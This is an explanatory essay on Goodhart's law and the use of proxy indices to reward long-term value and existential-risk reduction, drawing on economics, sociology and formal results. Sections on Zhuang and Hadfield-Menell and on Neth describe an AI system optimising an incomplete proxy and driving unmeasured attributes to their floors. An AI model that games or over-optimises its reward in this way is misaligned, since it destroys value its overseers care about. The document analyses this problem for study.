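# Goodhart's law and proxy indices for long-term value and existential-risk reduction

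## Why long-term value is tracked by proxies, and how targets distort them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to guide decisions. It began as a remark about British monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, science and artificial intelligence. It also applies to attempts to improve the far future or make a global catastrophe less likely. Nobody can observe progress on either, so governments and charities that want to reward it have to reward a proxy instead.

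### Why nobody can read the result off a record

Long-term value means how good the future turns out to be, counted over everyone who will ever live. LessWrong's *Existential risk* gives a rough figure of 10⁵⁴ potential future lives. A catastrophe that ended human history early would prevent nearly all of them, which is why people who care about long-term value pay so much attention to existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excludes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could recover from both.

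Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the options. A catastrophe can be defined by how things turned out or by the prospects at the time, and worse prospects can mean a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. Anyone who wants to measure existential-risk reduction has to settle these questions first, but the larger obstacle remains however they are settled.

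The effect of a road-safety law can show up in the death count within a year. If a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and a new law cuts them by a tenth, the count falls by about 1,000, while chance alone moves it by only a hundred or so. The effect of a programme that cuts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, is much harder to detect. The century passes safely with probability 0.91 if the programme works and 0.90 if it does nothing, so a safe century is only about 1.01 times as likely if it works. Someone who started at even odds that the programme works would be at 50.3% after a hundred safe years. There is also no second Earth to use as a control group, and if the catastrophe does come, there may be no one left to evaluate the programme.

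Past experience is a limited guide to existential risk. Bostrom observes that people learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, because such disasters happened many times. Trial and error can't work for extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it. Survival so far is also weak evidence of safety, since any living observer will find that humans have survived, however dangerous their history was. Asteroids are among the best-documented hazards, because craters on the Moon show how often large rocks arrive. Even so, Jean-Marc Salotti, a French scientist, put the odds of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, while the philosopher Toby Ord put them at 1 in a million. Engineered pathogens have no comparable record from which to estimate the risk.

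Bostrom takes "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. On that reading, the risk can fall either because the world becomes safer or because somebody does a better calculation, so any measure of existential-risk reduction depends partly on judgement.

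### Proxies, targets and fixed indices

So funders fall back on things they can count, such as warheads dismantled, laboratories inspected or safety papers published. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal, which is whatever the designer of the measure cares about. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator in much the same way. It also reports that indicator movements often start with "extreme optimism" about guiding society rationally, and that their practitioners can become unduly pessimistic when social change fails to follow.

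A proxy becomes a target when somebody attaches money, rank, promotion or training reward to it. (Training reward is the score that an AI system learns to raise.) A fixed index combines several proxies with weights that the designer sets in advance:

I = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a proxy and each w is its weight. The designer does not revise the proxies or weights while people are pursuing the index. Anything that matters to the true goal but is missing from the sum is an unmeasured attribute, and a fixed index of existential-risk reduction would have many of them.

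### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to help control inflation. Britain changed its system in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Each country tended to target whichever monetary aggregate (a way of counting money, such as cash plus certain bank deposits) had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and a property bust explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst in the aggregates countries had chosen as targets. The usual explanation, which McIntyre (2000) quotes from a reference book, is that financial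 institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". Money then moves into forms that the target leaves out.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observations. He later added that authorities that set a target want to report success, so they may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the number. People who quote him usually leave this out.

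The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion about social statistics, arguably earlier. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. Pressure to raise it distorted both the statistic and the sentencing, because police and prosecutors gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more old burglaries, quite possibly including some they had not committed.

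The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She had exams in mind. The more everyone expects high marks, the less the marks distinguish one student from another.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's is about prediction, and says that a correlation fails when policymakers rely on it, whether or not anybody cheats. Campbell's describes a failure that comes in degrees and damages the activity being measured as well as the number. Strathern's covers any measure and makes the failure sound total. According to *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, thinks that people who cite Goodhart usually "mean Campbell's law".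 That seems right for public policy, because a funder can replace a useless statistic faster than a damaged research field can recover.

Goodhart's sentence is also too strong if taken literally. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reports a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the correlation survived after governments promoted hand-washing because washing hands stops germs. Whether a proxy holds up depends on why it tracked the goal in the first place.

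### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort proxy failures into four types. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and accepts every state of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. Garrabrant explains all four types with basketball examples in *New paper* (2018), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

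Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Let M = G + X, where X is random error. A very high M probably contains a high G and also a lucky X. If G and X are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, then the expected value of G for a given M is

M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

If true value and noise have equal variances, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Height helps in basketball, so a team recruited on height alone will beat a random team, but it will play worse than its height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact metric. A careful user can correct for it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a true value that varies around zero with variance 1, and a proxy that adds or subtracts 10 at the toss of a coin. A reading of 10.3 almost certainly means a true value of 0.3, and a reading of −8 almost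 certainly means a true value of 2, so anyone who understands the noise picks the option that reads −8.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy goes beyond the range of values people saw when they checked it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the proxy fails because it relies on a simplified model, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes at a boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.

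In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal really are correlated, but improving the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any misunderstanding. Enough windmills in a windy place, for instance, will slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims, such as aspiring basketball professionals who lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a measure for purposes they already had from agents whose motive comes from the reward. The usual example of a reward backfiring is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras, though the story may be a legend.

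Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms set in at different levels of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how long agents work to raise the proxy. Regressional effects appear first, followed roughly by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A small pilot of an index may therefore miss the later effects, because it applies weak pressure and people who plan to exploit the index have good reason to wait until real money depends on it.

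*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional kind "isn't Goodhart" and that the taxonomy gives too little prominence to principal-agent cases, in which one party sets the measure and another does the work. The second objection matters more here because nearly every funding scheme is a principal-agent case.

### How agents respond to a target

When a funder pays others by a measure, they tend to respond in four ways, often at once.

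- They shift effort towards what counts. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews. They had no need to lie, since careful help earned them nothing.
- They game the measure, which means raising the proxy by means that do nothing for the true goal. Cobra breeders did this, and so did the police who traded leniency for confessions.
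- Those who already score well come forward. If a government pays landowners to leave forests standing, the keenest applicants may be people who never planned to fell a tree, a familiar worry about carbon credits. The scheme reports a success and nothing has changed.
- They come to care about the measure itself. In Vietnam the American military introduced the "body count" as a more conservative check on inflated casualty estimates. Commanders then judged units by it, and having bodies to count became an aim alongside holding territory. Strathern saw a gentler version at Cambridge, where a proposal of 1792 to mark all exam answers numerically brought with it "a new morality of attainment".

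The last response is the hardest to undo, because the people involved no longer notice a gap between the number and the purpose.

### A bad proxy and a spoiled one

A proxy's validity is how well it tracks the true goal before anyone is rewarded for it. Goodhart distortion is the weakening or reversal of that link once the proxy becomes a target. People often blame Goodhart's law when the proxy had poor validity from the start. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) separates the designer's problem of finding metrics closer to the goal from that of stopping the people being measured from distorting them. A proxy with poor validity needs replacing because auditing can't fix it, while a valid proxy that people are gaming may remain useful with audits, lower stakes or regular revision.

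In Goodhart's own case, a validity problem is easy to confuse with the effect of targeting. Each central bank chose the monetary aggregate with the best record. Some of that record must have been luck, so the bank should have expected the aggregate's performance to fall back towards the average even if no bank or borrower had reacted. This decline would be a validity problem. But it can't explain why the chosen aggregates did worse than the ones nobody chose. Targeting is the likely explanation for that difference.

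In principle, one could tell the two faults apart by comparing the proxy with the true goal before and after the proxy is rewarded. Central banks could do this because they could eventually see inflation and incomes, but nobody can do it for existential risk. A funder who counts safety papers cannot check whether the count tracked the risk last year, or whether it stopped doing so once grants depended on it. Both faults can therefore persist undetected for decades.

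There are four main views about what to do. The first is that any fixed set of proxies will fail if agents pursue it far enough, a claim supported by a mathematical theorem. The second is that imperfect proxies are still worth using if well-designed rules limit the gaming. The third is to pay for long-term work after people have judged its results, instead of trying to specify success in advance. The fourth is to use forecasts in place of results that are too distant to wait for.

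## The view that any fixed set of proxies fails if pursued far enough

Any list of things a funder can measure will leave out something that matters. On this view, an agent with enough time and power will eventually sacrifice the missing things to get more of the listed ones, however carefully the funder chose the list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supports this claim with a proof, based on a mathematical model of a person who gives a powerful AI system an incomplete goal. The mathematics doesn't require the agent to be a machine, so the results also apply to a ministry or a charity that maximises a fixed index.

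### Why missing attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True value, U, rises with every attribute. A constraint function, C, also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible because resources are finite. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The designer writes a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The agent then changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

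Their first theorem is that if the agent settles in some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose an index counts only inspected laboratories and dismantled warheads, and the agent has settled with trust between governments still above its floor. The agent could let trust slip a little, which would free resources without changing the index, and then spend those resources on more inspections, which would raise it. So the index was not at its maximum, and the agent had no reason to settle. The same argument works for every other unmentioned attribute, and it holds even when all the inspections and dismantled warheads are real.

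Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward an agent for the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the agent ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. When they ran the example, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

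Proponents of this view acknowledge that it is not always bad for an attribute to be at its minimum. If x and y cannot be negative, their sum can be at most 5, and true value is x + 2y, then an agent that maximises y alone ends at x = 0, y = 5, which is also the best possible state. The view therefore needs a further condition that makes it harmful for an attribute to reach its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a compactness condition. For every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or makes things bad. Their second theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute missing from it, a low enough floor on that attribute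 ensures that fully optimising the proxy eventually takes true value to u or below.

Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least u, one scores highest on the proxy. From there the agent can reduce an attribute the proxy omits and increase one it includes, as long as the omitted attribute is still above its floor. The new state scores higher on the proxy than every state worth at least u, so an agent that keeps raising the proxy must end up in states worth less than u. Since u can be any number, the harm has no limit. Compactness is not an unusual requirement. It holds, for instance, when value and cost both add up attribute by attribute, each attribute always costs at least some minimum amount per unit, and spending more on any one attribute brings gains that shrink towards zero.

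### Neth's replacement for compactness

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the theorem about floors but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of the harm, which he calls "proxy failure". The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which describes the same pattern in systems as different as governments, evolution and artificial intelligence.

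Neth's main example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. The constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), which has a value of about 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness drives beauty to zero. The constraint is then 2ˣ ≤ 19, so the agent ends at about (4.25, 0), which has a value of about 4.25. This is an improvement only if the world started with a value below that.

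| Starting state | Value at the start | Value after full optimisation | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. It is the most that anyone should give up to find out and pursue the true goal instead, and in this example it is 2.40. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy, so it is negative when maximising the proxy improves on the starting state.

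Compactness holds in this example, yet a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off. The damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth concludes that compactness is too weak, since it implies only that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low enough, and they may not be.

The compactness condition is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose no state can be worth less than −100. Then the set of states worth at least −100 includes every state that satisfies the cost limit, and without the floors that set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth's example passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the agent ends in the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds.

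This objection matters a great deal for existential risk. If the true goal is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, it cannot fall below zero, so compactness fails and the second theorem does not apply to an index of existential-risk reduction.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that don't have this problem. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one attribute above its floor that the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so it can't produce the best state. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would not leave everyone absent from the negotiation with nothing.

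Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a funder, who usually wants to improve on the present and has little hope of reaching the best possible world. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy must then eventually leave the world worse than it is today. A start at (3, 3) meets this condition because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but a start at (2, 2) does not.

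Actual Balance only requires judging whether one state is better or worse than another, so no one has to put a number on the future. Whether it holds for existential risk is a matter of judgement, but it seems likely to hold for most short indices. For example, an index might count inspections but leave out scientists' willingness to report accidents. If that willingness vanished, no number of inspections would plausibly make up for it.

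The damage can also come late. Suppose an agent starts at (2, 2) and first uses up the spare resources without reducing beauty. It reaches (4, 2), worth 6, a large improvement. From there it can gain only another 0.25 of happiness, and doing so lowers beauty by 2. A funder who watched the early stages would see the index and the world improve together, and nearly all the harm would come with the last small gains in the index.

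### Why a complete list would not be enough

One natural response is to include every attribute people value in the proxy. Neth notes that his results cover only proxies that leave attributes out, and that a proxy could instead include them all but weight them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates.

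Their result concerns the efficient frontier, the set of states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If the possible states are bounded, then for any low value η, there is a proxy of this kind whose full optimisation leads to a value of η or less if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less. They give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant on a budget, where both the number of meals and customer satisfaction matter. Some scoring rules that reward both would still lead it to serve as many meals as it can and give up satisfaction entirely.

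Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but note that they have not shown how likely a designer is to choose one. Neth's example suggests that wrong weights can be much less harmful than omissions. If the index includes both attributes but gives happiness three times its proper weight relative to beauty, the agent ends at about (3.91, 2.32), worth 6.23, which is 0.42 below the best. With nine times the proper weight, it ends at about (4.17, 1), worth 5.17. The weight has to be wrong by a factor of 19 before the result is as bad as leaving beauty out.

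The errors are mild here because each further unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before. With a straight-line constraint such as x + y ≤ 10, the agent puts everything into whichever attribute has the larger weight, so a small error in the weights can reverse the outcome. The designer of an index therefore needs to know how quickly returns diminish as well as what to include.

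An index of existential-risk reduction has a further problem, because most of the items it could list are means to safety. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching the final goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer also gives a reward of M/20 for being at an intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying there permanently. Similarly, a programme that scores points every year for inspecting dangerous laboratories does better on the index if the laboratories stay open.

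Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify for a fixed goal to be safe. They consider goals that score outcomes and pay no attention to how the agent brings them about. Under their assumptions, the number of bits of information about the true goal that the proxy must contain is at least

D / p

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, and so has to supply a long list of acceptable fallbacks.

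Marklund and colleagues think the total is prohibitive. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, and p is one in a million, the formula requires only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about another. People who design an index rely on such learning when they judge new cases by their similarity to old ones.

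In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a result that counts against the strongest version of this view. Under a mild condition, some proxy containing very little information can still improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. A proxy that is disastrous when fully optimised can therefore be useful when optimised lightly.

### Three remedies and what they require

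Neth considers three ways to avoid proxy failure and finds serious problems with all of them. One is to aim only for consistent preferences, without writing down a utility function. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency rules behaves as if they were maximising some utility function. One such rule is that a person who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. Neth objects that consistency puts no limit on what an agent wants, so a perfectly consistent AI system might still kill everyone. A foundation could likewise make consistent grants in pursuit of the wrong thing.

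Another remedy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour, is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value that a little more of it would add, divided by the resources it would use. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little more happiness uses four times as many resources as the same increase in beauty, so the designer should stop rewarding happiness and start rewarding beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the agent holds all the others constant, the world moves towards the best possible state.

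That proof assumes that the designer can measure every attribute, knows how each affects true value, and can revise the proxy quickly enough to keep up with the agent. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't do these things. The guarantee also fails without some limit on side effects, since an agent might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only safe policy in that worst case is to switch the agent off immediately. Neth still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure.

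The most modest remedy is for the designer to pick the best available proxy and halt the agent when true value starts to fall. The designer needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, and doesn't have to measure every attribute. In the example, this would stop the agent near (4, 2), with most of the gains intact. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, since true value may fall from the start, but it keeps the losses small.

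Neth recommends this for public policy, with some reservations. A policy's effects may be delayed, and true value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. Officials may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep a failing target.

The difficulty is more basic for existential risk, because no one can observe progress on the true goal getting worse and stop pursuing the proxies in time. Stopping early would have to depend on someone's judgement about the risk. This is the best argument for taking the view more seriously for existential risk than for schools or hospitals.

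Neth concludes that trying to do good by maximising a fixed measure is often self-defeating in the long run. He argues that a measure broad enough to capture what people value is too complicated to use, and that any measure simple enough to use will fail if pushed too far. He applies this argument to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

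### When people come to value the number itself

The last two remedies need someone who still cares about the true goal and is willing to check the proxy against it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) explains how an institution can lose such people. In value capture, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simple, often numerical, version of those values, which they adopt unchanged and which comes to dominate their decisions.

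Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they had not reached the step counts on their fitness trackers. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder give a more systematic example in their study of how a magazine's ranking affected American law schools. Schools abandoned distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, to protect their rank. The administrators may simply have been responding to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and less interest from applicants. But many applicants seem to have come to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

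Capture can occur even when no money is at stake. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, the committee behind it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and worked hard to improve their positions, though a better rank brought no concrete reward. If a funder publishes an index of existential-risk reduction "for information only", some people will probably still treat it as a target.

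Nguyen distinguishes capture from the controlled use of a proxy. In controlled use, someone who wants to be healthier might aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. Capture can happen without the person noticing, because people may still describe their values in the old terms while judging every case by the metric. A grant-maker could speak sincerely about humanity's long-term future and still approve whichever project scored highest. Controlled use is harder to maintain for existential risk, because nobody can feel its level as they can feel their own health.

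His main complaint is that ready-made values fit particular people and communities badly, though he doesn't claim that capture is always wrong. That complaint applies less to avoiding extinction, which is much the same goal for everyone. For existential risk, the greater harm of capture is that the people who might have noticed the index failing no longer would.

*A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer called AJ, applies a similar worry to whole governments. It responds to their book chapter on what a society would look like if it took longtermism seriously. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argued that even a state devoted entirely to the far future would look after its present citizens, because healthy and contented people do better work.

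AJ is less confident. Officials in such a state would have to rely on proxies, and they would claim to speak for future people, who cannot correct them. AJ expects the state to promote those who believe in the current targets and sideline those who doubt them. Restrictions on dissent would then seem normal, and whoever defined success would gain power. AJ describes this as a strong tendency that a society can resist with effort. The proposed defences include funding for critics, regular reviews, reversible decisions, and projects that produce evidence within years.

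The essay's main historical example is Soviet central planning, in which factories made heavy, useless goods to meet targets set in tonnes and officials who questioned the figures were not promoted. The essay cites no historical work for this, and the example fits its argument only partly, because bad harvests and empty shops were visible within months. Soviet planning is therefore better evidence of what happens when a state punishes bad news than when results are centuries away. The problem may be worse for existential risk in one respect, since even honest officials would see few failures to report.

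One of the chapter's authors replied to AJ that they agreed with most of this and wished the chapter had said more about it. Hadshar, after a quick reading of the essay, replied that the chapter had not endorsed the picture of longtermism that AJ attacked, and had argued only that people who accept that picture still have reason to care for the present. She added that she is no longer confident in this argument, because if AI makes human workers unnecessary, the state loses its practical reason to look after them.

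Her doubt fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model closely. In a state that cared only about the far future, present welfare would be an attribute the proxy left out. It would be safe while it helped the state reach its target, but the state would have reason to cut it once it stopped helping.

### How far is far enough?

The theorems about floors and balance describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes. A proxy might work well for a century or fail within a year. Neth acknowledges this and quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. That is a fair general warning, but for a particular hazard, timing may determine whether a proxy is adequate. If most of the danger from some technology will come in the next twenty years, a proxy that stays useful for thirty is good enough.

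The proof about floors also depends on every attribute competing for the same resources. In practice, some attributes support each other. Scientists who report accidents freely may make inspections easier, which would give an agent that wanted more inspections a reason to protect honest reporting. Such support can disappear, as Hadshar's worry about AI shows, but while it lasts, the attribute missing from the proxies need not fall.

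The agent's degree of control also matters, because the agent in the model can move every attribute as far as the constraint allows. A foundation with a modest budget can't reduce trust between governments to its minimum, whatever its index rewards, but a large state or a very capable AI system might come much closer. Neth warns against relying on a lack of control for safety, since outside events may also create conditions in which the proxy no longer works.

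In other ways, Neth's model is too optimistic. It assumes that the designer can measure the listed attributes perfectly, so the agent can raise the proxy only by producing more of something people want. Real agents can also game the measure, which could make a proxy fail long before they run short of resources.

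## The view that imperfect proxies are worth using when the rules are well designed

A funder that rejects every flawed measure still has to decide who gets the money. It can stop paying for the work or leave the choice to officials whose reasons outsiders can't check. People who defend measurement argue that funders should compare a proxy with these alternatives, and that even an imperfect proxy can do better.

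Supporters of this view also hold that the designer controls much of the damage a proxy does. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model keeps raising the proxy until it can go no higher. But a real designer decides how much money depends on the proxy, who knows the formula, how often it changes and who checks the figures. Those choices determine how hard people try to raise the proxy and how easily they can cheat.

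### Paying for one task at the expense of another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that many employers pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output, because most jobs involve several tasks and a bonus for one of them changes how people divide their time. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't capture.

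In a simple version of the model, an agent spends t₁ hours on a task that the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one that it can't. The work has a personal cost, C. The cost of an extra hour can be negative at first, because many people enjoy some work, but it rises as they tire. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per measured hour. The agent adds hours to each task until one more hour would cost as much as it pays, which is α for the measured task and nothing for the other. If the tasks compete for the same energy, a higher α leads to more measured work, which makes each hour of unmeasured work more tiring, so the agent does less of it.

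Suppose a foundation employs someone to inspect laboratories and to win scientists' trust, so that they report accidents. It can measure only the inspections. The employee's personal cost, in dollars a week, is

C = 5t₁² + 5t₂² + 5t₁t₂ − 150(t₁ + t₂)

The last term represents the employee's satisfaction from doing the work, and the t₁t₂ term makes the two tasks compete. Without a bonus, the employee spends ten hours on each task. Every $30 of bonus increases inspection by four hours and reduces trust-building by two. An hour of inspection is worth $60 to the foundation.

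| Bonus per inspection hour | Inspection hours | Trust-building hours | Net gain if an hour of trust-building is worth $60 | Net gain if it is worth $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 | 14 | 8 | +$60 | −$60 |
| $60 | 18 | 6 | $0 | −$240 |

Net gain is the change in the value of the work, minus the change in the employee's personal cost, compared with paying no bonus. The bonus itself cancels out, since the foundation loses what the employee gains. If the measure is exact, the best bonus is

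α = b₁ − k·b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the values of an hour of measured and unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each extra measured hour. In this example, k is one half. The best bonus is $30 if the two kinds of work are equally valuable, and zero if trust-building is worth twice as much as the measured work. A noisy measure lowers the best bonus if the agent dislikes risk. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the foundation should pay a larger bonus than it would if they were unrelated.

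In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the care and attention to detail without which the job is worthless. The builder cares only about the total effort, not how it is divided. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all the effort into punctuality, so a fixed wage is best even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The result depends on the builder being willing to do some good work without a bonus. That seems a fair assumption about people who chose a career in reducing existential risk, but not about a firm that takes part only for the money.

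Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that, as an alternative to weak incentive pay, an employer with two workers can do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. The foundation could pay one person by results to inspect laboratories and another a fixed salary to build trust.

Ownership can also make strong short-term rewards safer. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this difference by noting that an owner who neglected the restaurant's long-term value would bear the loss. A funder can't make a grantee the owner of the far future, so this safeguard isn't available for long-term value.

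### Making a measure harder to game

Manheim accepts that people will exploit badly designed metrics but denies that metrics are "doomed to eventually fail". He discusses several ways to make gaming harder, all of which have drawbacks.

One option is to keep the measure secret, since people can't game a measure they don't know about. In exams, for example, students know the subject but not the questions. Secrecy fails if people don't understand the goal, just as students who didn't know an exam's subject would have little reason to study. It also wears off, because people infer the measure from who gets rewarded, and managers who want good results have a reason to leak it. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when designers use them once and then replace them. Secret measures also reduce trust, and the law sometimes requires public bodies to disclose their criteria.

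Randomisation can make faking unprofitable, but it leaves part of the reward to chance. Suppose a funder can afford to check only two of ten proxies and pays $10 for each good result, while faking a result costs $3. If the funder announces the two proxies in advance, faking both earns a profit of $14. If it draws them at random afterwards, faking any one proxy brings in only $2 on average, less than the $3 it costs. Honest work that improves all ten still earns $20, but honest work that improves only one also earns just $2 on average, so the draw discourages specialists. The draw can also seem unfair, since two equally good grantees may receive different amounts.

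Diversification means adding measures. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't count. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to cut art classes. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, art would no longer be an unmentioned attribute that the school can cut back without lowering its score. But each new measure gives people something else to game and makes the scheme harder to understand. Extra measures also do little good if people can cheat on all of them in the same way, as when students copy answers in every subject. Whether schools and hospitals have gained from longer lists of indicators is an empirical question.

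A designer can also choose the metric after people have acted, when any gaming is visible. But whoever chooses it may favour their friends or justify a decision they have already made, and the late feedback weakens the incentive. Manheim suggests a compromise in which the designer publishes a list of measures in advance and an uninvolved third party later drops those that people have gamed. The threat of losing a measure gives people a reason not to game it. Some funders would go further and pay for results only after judging them.

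Designers can also limit how much anyone gains from a higher score, for example by paying people to meet a required standard but not to exceed it. This reduces optimisation pressure, but people may treat the limit as a target. When regulators capped the hours airline crews could work and made airlines log them, the airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Some crews may have worked more than before.

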